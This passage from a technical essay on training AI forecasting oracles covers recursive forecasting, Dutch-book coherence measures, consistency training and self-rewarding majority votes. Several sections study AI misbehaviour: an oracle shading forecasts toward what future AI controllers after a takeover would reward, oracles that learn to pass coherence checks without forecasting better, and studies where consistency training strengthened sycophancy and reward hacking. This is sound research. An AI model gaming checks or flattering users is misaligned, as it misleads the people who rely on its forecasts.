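Language models seem to make predictable errors of this general type. In *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), a second model rated how strongly a language model favoured an answer at the start and end of its reasoning. An ideal reasoner's starting view would not predict the direction of the change. But models that initially favoured an answer tended to favour it more strongly by the end, including on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and a stronger tendency was associated with worse Brier scores. Random noise in the first rating can't explain this result, because it would have produced the opposite pattern. However, the experiment measured changes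 within one stretch of reasoning, not between forecasts made on different dates.

### The outcome at the end of the chain

Without a final outcome, the scheme fails. If the oracle answers 73% every month, or any other fixed number, every forecast matches the next one and every penalty is zero. An honest oracle would do worse, because its forecasts change when news arrives, and in the November example the expected penalty for this is 0.0075. Only scoring against what the river actually does penalizes the oracle for settling on an arbitrary number.

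Recursive forecasting shortens the wait for a reward but does not help with questions that never resolve. For "Would the money have done more good elsewhere?", the developer could end the chain of forecasts with a panel's verdict in 2036, but the oracle would then be forecasting the panel's verdict rather than whether the money would have done more good.

A poor final measurement causes a similar problem. Arun imagines asking the oracle which technique for detecting dangerous AI systems will work best, with success measured on test models that researchers have deliberately given hidden flaws. The oracle would have an incentive to recommend whichever technique does best on the test models, even if that technique misses real dangers.

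### Who controls the reward, and whether the oracle believes it

The developer must still control the reward when the chain ends. Arun is mainly concerned with questions about AI systems seizing power. If the oracle expected such systems to control its last reward, it would have a reason to give the answers they would reward, and this would distort each earlier forecast too. Ending the chain just before the takeover would not prevent this, because the new controllers could still change the final reward soon afterwards. Arun therefore recommends the method mostly for events that will resolve well before a takeover, or for early warning signs such as safety controls starting to fail.

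Ordinary events could break the chain too. Somebody has to keep the records for the council's flood question and score the last forecast in 2046. If the oracle expects the company to have closed by then, nothing ties its last forecast to the actual outcome, and by the same backward reasoning nothing ties the earlier forecasts to it either.

The oracle also has to believe that the developer will do what it announced. An oracle that suspects a test may return to giving answers that merely look good. Arun recommends that developers build a record of keeping their commitments to AI systems. Arun adds that the method might work almost as well if developers rewarded only some of the forecasts. That seems right for an oracle with no other preferences. But if the developer scores only a fraction f of the forecasts, the shift caused by the preference above becomes b/(2f) per step under the Brier score.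 Scoring one forecast in ten would turn a shift of one percentage point into a shift of ten.

Arun also advises against using the forecasts as a target for optimizing another system. If a developer trained a planning system to propose the flood policy with the fewest forecast recorded floods, it might learn to propose removing the river gauges. The oracle could then correctly forecast that the records would show no floods. Self-fulfilling forecasts are another problem, but they affect every method that scores forecasts against outcomes.

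### What has been tested

Arun reports no experiment, and there seems to be no published test of recursive forecasting on long-range questions. The closest work differs in important ways.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast the same events on several dates but scored every forecast against the final outcome. Their training set had 1,028 Polymarket events and 3,965 combinations of event and date, all within seven months. On later events, the Brier score, summed over all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. Training on several dates worked better than training on one. In one version the model kept a notebook between dates, but it was not rewarded when its earlier notes improved later forecasts.

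*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the differences between its successive forecasts before the outcome is known. The system returns to an open question, looks for evidence it missed earlier, and writes guidance for its next attempt. This improved its forecasts more than repeated attempts alone did. But the system doesn't score the earlier forecast against the later one, and it updates only the written guidance, not the model's weights.

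As a simple first test, a developer could use Ye and colleagues' data to train one model on the outcomes and another on the next forecast in each series, then compare them on new events. That would show whether the method works over weeks or months. A test at the council's horizon would need a model trained only on old texts, like the one suggested earlier for outcome training. The developer would give it each later year's evidence in turn and check the first of its nineteen yearly forecasts against what had happened by 2026.

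## Measuring whether a set of forecasts is coherent

Recursive forecasting compares forecasts of one event that an oracle made on different dates. A developer can also compare forecasts of different events made on the same date, which requires no waiting. If an oracle gives a 20% chance of a flood before 2036 and a 17% chance of one before 2046, at least one forecast is wrong, because every flood before 2036 is also a flood before 2046. A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them.

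### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a language model that forecast a share's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833.

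We can treat each probability as the price of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. A trader buys a third of a contract on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a contract on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either narrow range, the trader collects a third on that contract and pays out a third on the wide one. If it falls outside both, nobody pays anything. The trader keeps the difference of 0.0111 either way. The three stakes add up to 1, so 0.0111 is the guaranteed profit per unit staked.

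Bruno de Finetti published a theorem in 1937 showing that a finite set of forecasts is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. One direction is easy to prove. If some probability distribution fits all the forecasts, then every bet at prices set by the forecasts has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of those bets. A Dutch book would make money in every outcome and so have a positive expected profit, so none can exist.

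For the other half, we can represent the forecasts as a point with one coordinate per forecast. Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. The coherent sets of forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these outcome points. If the oracle's forecasts lie outside the region these averages form, a flat surface separates them from it, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

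Andrews (2026) emphasises the "if and only if" in *Revealed Rationality*. If a set of forecasts passes this test, no further test of the same forecasts can show that they are incoherent.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. To calculate it, the developer first lists the most detailed outcomes that the questions can tell apart. If the council asks about a flood before 2036, a first flood between 2036 and 2045, and a flood before 2046, there are three such outcomes: a first flood in the earlier period, a first flood in the later period, and no flood. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. Let pᵢ be the forecast for event i and bᵢ the trader's stake on it, which is negative for a sale. The measure is

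max over b, with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

For each way of placing the bets, a trader finds the outcome that gives the lowest profit, then chooses the bets for which that lowest profit is highest. Total stakes must be limited because the trader could otherwise double the profit by doubling every bet. Finding these bets is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

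The developer can compute the measure today, even for a flood in 2045 or an event that nobody will ever check, because the formula does not contain the true answers. The values of M follow from the wording of the questions, and the oracle supplies p.

The same number also measures how far the forecasts are from coherence. It is the smallest ε for which the developer could make the set coherent by moving each forecast by at most ε. In the share example, the developer would raise the two narrow forecasts by 0.0111 each and lower the wide one by 0.0111, so that both sides equal 0.8056.

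Coherence is hard to check across many questions because the number of possible combinations of answers grows so quickly. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions have over a million. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of questions grows. Developers therefore usually check small groups of questions, but this can miss contradictions. Suppose an oracle gives each of three places a 40% chance of being the first where water comes over the wall. Checking the forecasts in pairs would find no problem, since any two add up to 80%, but all three add up to an impossible 120%.

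### Ten checks on small groups of questions

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten checks on groups of two to four forecasts. In the table, F is the oracle's forecast. P is the event that the river rises to within 30 centimetres of the top of the wall, or goes over it, before 2030. Q is a flood before 2046. The last column shows forecasts that pass the checks.

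| Check | Rule | Coherent example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(Q) + F(not Q) = 1 | 17% + 83% = 100% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same forecast | 17% and 17% |
| Consequence | If one event implies another, it is no more likely | Flood before 2036: 9%; before 2046: 17% |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 11.4%, with F(P) = 20% and F(Q) = 17% |
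| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most their sum | 25.6% |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 20% + 17% = 25.6% + 11.4% |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 25.6% = 20% + 5.6% |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 20% × 57% = 11.4% |
| CondCond | The same with a third event, such as water reaching the hospital | 20% × 57% × 50% = 5.7% |
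| ExpEvidence | F(Q) = F(Q given P) × F(P) + F(Q given not P) × (1 − F(P)) | 17% = 57% × 20% + 7% × 80% |

Paleka and colleagues also measure violations by a trader's guaranteed profit, but they limit the trader in a different way. Instead of capping the stakes, they let the price move as the trader trades. Someone who moves a price from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not, which is the improvement in the logarithmic score. The violation is the largest total that the trader can guarantee over all the forecasts in the group. For a forecast p of an event and a forecast r of its opposite, this equals

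−2 log(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

On the logarithmic measure, forecasts of 50% and 60% have a violation of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but their violation is about 0.057. The linear program scores both pairs 0.05. For questions about floods, the logarithmic measure seems more useful, because confusing a 1% risk with an 11% risk is usually worse than confusing 50% with 60%.

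A second measure, which Paleka and colleagues call frequentist, treats each forecast as a noisy estimate and counts how many standard deviations the set of forecasts is from coherence. They set its threshold to be about as strict as the first measure's.

### What coherence says about accuracy

If coherent forecasters were also accurate, a developer could use these checks now to judge forecasts for 2046. Paleka and colleagues tested this on eight language models from 2024, most both with and without instructions to reason first. They used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that they generated from news articles, all resolved by late August 2024. They measured the correlation across forecasters between average violation and Brier score. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

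| Measure of the forecaster | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional checks did best on both sets of questions. This makes some sense, because a forecaster has to think about how two events are related to pass them, whereas negation takes only a subtraction. But there were at most 15 forecasters, so a correlation below about 0.5, including the strange negative one for negation, is hard to distinguish from zero.

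Paleka and colleagues warn that better models may simply be better at both tasks. The last row of the table supports this, since scores on an exam unrelated to forecasting predicted the Brier scores almost as well as the ten checks combined. The frequentist measure did better, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

Andrews and Sarkar's study of fifteen models is more recent and includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They chose 100 pairs of a share and a date between August and December 2025, and gave each model the share's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Ranking the models by guaranteed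 profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The Brier scores fall in a narrow range in large part because daily returns are nearly unpredictable. If returns roughly follow a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only how often they land in each bin would score about 0.2, so even an excellent model had little room to improve on that.

Part of the correlation also follows from arithmetic. Dragonevskiy extends a known result that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent set improves the Brier score whatever happens. For example, forecasts of 60% for both an event and its opposite always incur penalties of 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52, while forecasts of 50% and 50% would total 0.50. The avoidable loss is the sum of the squared distances between the original and coherent forecasts, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. For Mistral Small 3.2,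 this loss is at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003 per question, which is a noticeable part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models, but for GPT-OSS-120B it is negligible.

This makes coherence a sensitive way to tell models apart. Andrews and Sarkar found a clear difference in coherence for 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models, but a clear difference in Brier scores for only 32. The more coherent model in a pair doesn't necessarily give better advice, though. They point out that a forecaster who is certain every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. An oracle that always answers 50% also passes the negation, paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks.

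Accuracy and coherence can also move in opposite directions within one model. When Chandak and colleagues trained their model on outcomes, violations of the And check fell by 75% and violations of the Consequence check by 67%, but violations of the Negation check rose by 46%. A developer who had tested only Negation would have thought the model was getting worse. Paleka and colleagues also caution that a model rewarded for coherence could learn to do well on these checks without forecasting any better.

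### Tests on questions that are still open

Paleka and colleagues generated 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. From these they built 3,000 groups of questions, 300 for each check, and used them to test GPT-4o with instructions to reason first. It failed the Cond check on 66% of the groups, CondCond on 65%, Negation on 49% and Consequence on 7%. Consequence is easier to pass than Negation, because a forecaster only has to put the probabilities of two events in the right order, while Negation requires two numbers to match.

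These failure rates are similar to those of another 2024 model, OpenAI's o1-mini, on questions that resolved within months. o1-mini failed Cond on 41% and 66% of the groups in the two collections, and Negation on 58% and 52%. Paleka and colleagues call the 2028 results the best available proxy for comparing models' long-term forecasting ability, with many caveats. The main one is that the correlations between coherence and accuracy come entirely from short-term questions, and nobody has yet shown that the more coherent of two oracles forecasts better over several years.

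Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a share's return on a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, assuming that the company would still be listed. The guaranteed profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, about four times the figure for the next day. The prompts for distant dates were longer and more complicated, which may have caused the extra incoherence. The profits did not increase between two and ten years, but this result may not apply to the council's question, which is about everything that happens over nineteen years. A single day's return in 2035 is much the same kind of quantity as tomorrow's.

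Another of their experiments is closer to the council's problem because it linked events on different days. They compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the answers depended on each other. In the linked sets, the model gave a probability for an event on one day, and for that event combined with each of the two possible results on another day. The guaranteed profit was 0.0021 higher on average in the linked sets, an increase about equal to the entire profit in the basic test. A forecast for 2046 that depends on rainfall, upstream building and maintenance has many more links of this kind.

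### How the wording of the prompt changes coherence

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven remarks from the person asking for the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most remarks made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and the worst raised its incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came when the person said they felt optimistic, and when they gave a gut feeling of around 70% but admitted knowing little about forecasting.

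The gut feeling probably makes the forecasts less coherent because the model receives the same number whichever event the question is about. Suppose an oracle would otherwise give 17% for a flood and 83% for no flood, but moves each answer a tenth of the way towards a gut feeling of 70%. It will then give 22.3% and 81.7%, which add up to 104%. If a council member mentions a hunch when asking about the flood, the answer may partly reflect the hunch.

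Relevant information can also reduce coherence. Adding a news headline about the company greatly reduced it, and so did instructions to start from how often past returns fell in each range, although supplying those frequencies without the instructions made the model more coherent. Random variation between answers explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions, so averaging the repetitions helped only slightly.

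Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. The remaining incoherence was about the size of rounding errors. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing questions that had a weaker logical connection made the answers less coherent.

This may explain why studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, access to web search and asked it related questions one at a time. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the typical (root-mean-square) error was 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the typical error was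 47 points. Separate searches may find different evidence for each question, which would add to the contradictions.

The council should ask its flood questions together, because contradictory numbers are hard to use when deciding about the wall. But a developer testing the oracle should ask them in separate sessions, because a model that sees all the questions at once can make its answers consistent without knowing anything more about the river.

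## Rewarding coherence in place of accuracy

A developer can measure coherence without waiting for any outcome, which makes it an attractive training signal. The developer would ask groups of related questions in separate sessions and reduce the reward by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

### Why repairing forecasts always lowers the total loss

The argument for rewarding coherence is that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones lowers the total Brier penalty whatever happens. For example, if an oracle gives a 60% chance to a flood and a 60% chance to no flood, changing both to 50% lowers the total from 0.52 to 0.50.

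The proof of de Finetti's theorem treats the two forecasts, for a flood and for no flood, as the coordinates of a point. A flood is then (1, 0), no flood is (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The nearest coherent point to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the step between them is at right angles to the line. By Pythagoras' theorem, the penalty for (0.6, 0.6) is the squared length of that step, 0.02, plus the penalty for (0.5, 0.5), 0.50. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) therefore lowers the penalty by 0.02 whether or not there is a flood.

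The same argument works for any number of questions. Let q be the forecasts, π the nearest coherent forecasts and w the outcome. Dragonevskiy, building on a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues, shows that

|q − w|² ≥ |q − π|² + |π − w|²

This holds because the angle at π between the directions to q and to w is never less than 90 degrees. If it were, a short step from π towards w would end closer to q. The new point would also be coherent, because any average of two coherent sets of forecasts is coherent. So π would not have been the coherent point nearest to q.

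For the oracle that gives 20% to a flood before 2036 and 17% to a flood before 2046, the nearest coherent forecasts are 18.5% for both. The change lowers the total penalty by 0.00045 if the first flood comes before 2036 or if none comes before 2046, and by 0.03 if the first flood comes between 2036 and 2045.

The guarantee covers only the total. If the honest forecasts are 9% and 17%, the oracle was already right about 2046, and the repair makes that forecast worse. A council that looks only at the 2046 figure would then get worse advice from the more coherent oracle.

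Another argument is that ordinary training leaves some incoherence that more data cannot remove. Suppose half the authors in the training text think the wall will fail and half think it will hold. Three quarters of the worried authors write in technical language, and three quarters of the others write casually. A model that imitates this text perfectly will give a 75% chance of failure when the question is phrased technically and 25% when the same question is phrased casually. Dragonevskiy points out that the usual training loss never compares the two answers. A penalty for the difference between them would compare them, but it would not show which authors were right.

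### Every coherent answer earns full marks

The coherence penalty does not depend on outcomes, so it cannot favour one coherent set of forecasts over another. In the table, the honest forecasts are 9% for a flood before 2036 and 17% for one before 2046. The last column shows how much each pair of forecasts adds to the expected total Brier penalty.

| Forecasts for 2036 and 2046 | Coherence penalty | Added Brier penalty |
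|---|---|---|
| 9% and 17% | 0 | 0 |
| 18.5% and 18.5% | 0 | 0.009 |
| 20% and 17% | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| 0% and 0% | 0 | 0.037 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.277 |
| 100% and 100% | 0 | 1.517 |

A reward for coherence penalizes only the oracle that answers 20% and 17%, even though it is more accurate than three of the others. The theorem about repairs doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only moves to the nearest coherent forecasts. The reward is just as high for a move to any other coherent forecasts, and a model may find it easier to learn to give a constant answer or to be completely certain.

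Using many different checks prevents some of these shortcuts. The oracle that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use, but it fails the check called "But" and the two conditional checks. However, an oracle that answers with certainty according to one complete but false account of the future would pass any set of coherence checks, because its answers are perfectly coherent.

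### Repairing forecasts without training

To test whether more coherent forecasts are also better, Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which adjusts a model's answers without training the model. For each question, it writes a related one, such as the negation, and puts both to GPT-4o mini. It then finds the coherent forecasts that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the one for the original question.

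One round doesn't always make the system coherent. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system would answer about 55% to the original question and about 65% to the first paraphrase, so its answers would still disagree. Paleka and colleagues therefore also applied the system to its own output, up to four times.

The forecasts became more coherent on the checks that the system used, most of all on Negation and least on ExpEvidence. Coherence on other checks and accuracy did not reliably improve. The experiments were preliminary and used only three of the ten checks, but the lack of a reliable gain in accuracy is not very surprising. If an event is forecast at 50% and its negation at 60%, the guaranteed gain in Brier score is only 0.0025 per question, which would be hard to detect in a test of ordinary size. The system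 also returns only one forecast from each group, and under the theorem, any single forecast can get worse.

Dragonevskiy tried a similar repair on a small model's answers to factual questions. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. The drop doesn't contradict the theorem, since the repair used a different measure of distance and the test counted correct answers instead of squared errors, but it does show how narrow the theorem's guarantee is.

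### Adding a coherence penalty to training

Most proposals for training on coherence keep another signal alongside it. Andrews suggests the trader's guaranteed profit as a penalty, without an experiment, and says that it should complement other training signals and not replace them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader case for rewarding consistency between answers to related questions. They recommend minimising a sum of the form

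loss against known answers + λ × inconsistency

where λ sets the weight on consistency. Without the first term, they warn, a model could avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that it says nothing useful.

Dragonevskiy's experiments test this most directly. The basic version trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on factual questions with known answers. Another version added a penalty for incoherence between a statement and its negation, and between two formats of the same question. A later experiment reduced this penalty's weight and added a Brier score for statements in the coherence checks whose truth was known.

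| Training | Incoherence on negation | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55% |
| Known answers only (4 runs) | 0.331 | 86% |
| Known answers and coherence (4 runs) | 0.003 | 79% |
| Known answers only (10 later runs) | 0.282 | 83% |
| Known answers, coherence and Brier score (10 later runs) | 0.0015 | 85% |

The coherence penalty almost eliminated incoherence on negation, but two of the first four runs sacrificed accuracy to achieve this. They did no better than chance on questions that required a short chain of reasoning, even though training also rewarded correct answers. Dragonevskiy found two patterns of failure, one with every probability near 50% and the other with extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the facts.

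With the Brier score added, eight of the ten runs met the stability criteria, and one of the other two narrowly missed them. The later experiment also kept the best version of the model from each run, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the Brier score. In a separate test without the coherence penalty, the Brier score reduced incoherence on negation by a factor of 2.4. It did not improve agreement between the two question formats; only the coherence penalty did.

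Accuracy was 85% with coherence training and 83% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. So the experiments show that a developer can add coherence without losing accuracy, but not that coherence improves accuracy. On a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on new facts fell to 51% in one of four runs, although this did not happen in four runs with other settings. The work has not been peer reviewed, and the questions were about facts such as capital cities and mountain heights. There is no comparable test on forecasts.

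### When agreement spreads knowledge

Coherence can improve accuracy when a model has learned information that it uses in one kind of output but not in another. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. They also taught the model to state that chance for half of the coins. For the other half, the model could produce realistic flips but could not state the chance.

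They then took 40 of these other coins and rewarded the model for stating chances that matched its own flips. On ten coins left out of this training, the R² between the model's stated chances and its flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. The R² between its stated chances and the true chances reached 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a model that had learned the true chances of all 90 other coins directly.

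This worked because the flips, which came from training on real data, were better informed than the stated chances, and the reward changed only the stated chances. If the reward had changed both, the model could also have reached agreement by making its flips less accurate. A developer who rewards an oracle for coherence could likewise hold fixed whichever forecasts have the most support from outcomes.

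Training a model to be consistent can also spread its faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave 108 open models various flaws and then tested seven ways of training them to be consistent. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how it is scored, and the best methods did so in about 80% of runs. But it increased sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, more often than it reduced it. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

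Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to remove faults that vary between answers and strengthen faults that are stable. An oracle that reliably gives the council the answer it seems to want has a stable fault. Penalizing the oracle for changing its answer when the wording reveals the council's hopes should help in principle, but the two methods of this kind that Africa and Mani tested also increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

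### Rewarding the model's own majority answer

Several research groups have used agreement as the only reward. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model answers the same question many times. Answers that match the most common one earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.

This can work at first because a majority is often more reliable than a single answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of 31 independent attempts will be correct about 87% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 13%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes questions the model usually gets wrong from mistakes due to the particular sample of answers. More attempts reduce the sampling mistakes, but they make a wrong majority more likely on questions the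 model usually gets wrong.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, with 32 attempts per problem. At its best, the model scored roughly twice as high on new problems as before training. On two of three training sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers. On the third and hardest set, it improved for about 400 to 600 steps and then deteriorated sharply, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

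After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its reward was close to the maximum because all of its attempts agreed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another small model that answered 0 to two unrelated science problems. In both cases, its reasoning had reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams of sucrose in one of them, before it wrote 0 and received the full reward.

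*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall across the methods it compared, including some that reward a model's confidence instead of its majority answer. All of these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. How soon the collapse came depended mainly on whether the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy, not on the details of the method. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, so these methods may still be useful for briefly adapting a model to a particular task. Newer versions add safeguards against wrong majorities, but as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes, the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

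For forecasts, a reward for the majority answer would be harmful from the start. Suppose the oracle answers yes or no to the flood question and says yes in 17% of its attempts, which matches the evidence. Most attempts say no, so training pushes the 17% towards zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the most common answer goes to 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is right. The correct answer to a mathematics problem should have a probability of 1, but the oracle should keep the probability of a flood at 17%.

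### Searching a model for a consistent set of truths

A related line of research looks for what a model already represents as true instead of rewarding what it says. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues looked for a pattern in a model's internal activity that behaves like truth. They gave the model each statement and its negation, and fitted a simple function that turns the model's internal state into a probability. If p is the probability for the statement and r the probability for its negation, the function minimises

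(p + r − 1)² + min(p, r)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second pushes one of them to zero, which rules out the useless solution of 50% for everything. It also makes the method unsuitable for uncertain events, because honest forecasts of 17% and 83% have a loss of 0.029, while certainty in either direction has a loss of zero.

Negating a statement also reverses properties other than truth, such as whether a typical engineer would agree with it or whether the council hopes it is so. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues made this objection formally in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* and supported it with experiments. When the prompts included a fictional character's opinion, the method often found that opinion instead of the truth.

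Internal Coherence Maximization, which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues presented in 2025, searches for a whole set of labels at once. It scores a set higher when the model can predict each label from the others and when the labels don't contradict each other. On several tasks with known answers, training on the labels it found worked about as well as training on the correct ones. But the method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. For example, it failed to find an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun.

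These results give some hope for questions whose answers the model already knows. Nobody knows yet whether the river will flood before 2046, so such a search could at most find the model's own best judgement. It might equally find the conventional view among engineers, which is just as consistent and perhaps easier to predict.

### Logical induction

In one theory, requiring coherence does lead to the truth. Logical induction (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, until somebody computes a distant digit of π, 10% is a sensible probability that it is a 7.

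The theory treats the probabilities as daily prices in a market. A separate process keeps proving theorems, and every new proof rules out some of the possibilities. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The prices must be set so that no trader whose strategy a computer can calculate reasonably quickly exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an algorithm can meet this requirement, and that its prices become fully coherent in the limit.

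The prices also become accurate, because proofs keep arriving. If the market kept pricing provable statements at 50 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy them, wait for the proofs and make money. The proofs therefore serve the same purpose as outcomes in ordinary training. A proof can settle a digit of π but not whether a river floods, so the council's oracle would need a stream of observations instead. The theory also doesn't establish how soon any particular price will become accurate, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

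### Combining coherence with outcomes

Adding a coherence penalty to a proper scoring rule doesn't change which answer is best when every question eventually resolves. Honest probabilities minimise the expected Brier score, and they are also coherent, so their penalty is zero. The penalty can therefore speed up learning or reduce noise without, in principle, giving the oracle an incentive to be dishonest.

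The harder case is an oracle that is rewarded for accuracy on some questions and only for coherence on the rest. How much it can learn about the rest depends on how much the answers to the first group logically constrain the others. Suppose the oracle has learned from outcomes that the chance of a flood in 2027 is 1%. Any probability from 1% to 100% for a flood before 2046 would then be coherent.

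Other groups of questions are much more tightly connected. In the earlier ExpEvidence example, 17% is the only chance of a flood that is coherent with the forecasts for a near-overtopping and for a flood with and without one. If the oracle answered 30%, a coherence penalty that held those three forecasts fixed would correct the answer to 17%. The correction would be only as good as the three forecasts. If they came from old records, the oracle would still miss the effect of a changing climate.

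Rewarding coherence is therefore most useful when the oracle has several good forecasts but fails to combine them. A developer who only wants consistent numbers for a report to the council can get them more easily by asking the related questions together or adjusting the answers afterwards.

### Detecting an oracle that games the checks

The developer should keep some kinds of check out of training. If an oracle improves on Negation and Paraphrase but not on the conditional checks, it has probably learned a trick that works on those two. The developer should also vary the wording of the checks. In one of Dragonevskiy's tests, a trained model had an incoherence of less than 0.00001 on the phrase for negation that it had seen in training, and 0.005 on a different phrase. A model without coherence training had an incoherence of 0.126, so most of the improvement was real, but the test with the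 familiar phrase had exaggerated it.

If the list of checks is fixed, the oracle can also learn to pass only those checks. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random for each question, or having another model look for checks that the oracle is likely to fail. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version of the second idea with a small network that divided its bets between genuine contradictions and decoys from which nobody could profit. Without being told which were which, it learned to put about 75% of its bets on the genuine ones. The questions came from templates, so it is unclear how well this would work on free-text questions.

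No coherence check can detect an oracle that is consistently wrong, so the developer also needs some questions that resolve. These make a complete collapse fairly easy to detect. If events of some kind happen 17% of the time, about 21 independent questions are enough to distinguish an oracle that always answers 50% from an honest one, using the same two-standard-error threshold as before, and about 78 are enough for one that always answers 0%. Shafayat and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. In their experiment, the collapse also coincided with a sudden jump in the reward and a sharp departure from the original model's behaviour.

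These tests can use only questions that resolve soon. An oracle that recognises distant dates could forecast next month's river levels honestly and still give the same convenient answer to every question about 2046. The developer should therefore check separately whether the long-range forecasts still change when the evidence does. If the oracle gives 17% both for a wall in good repair and for the same wall with a crack in it, the answers are coherent, but the oracle has probably stopped forecasting.

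## Rewarding answers that predict other people's answers

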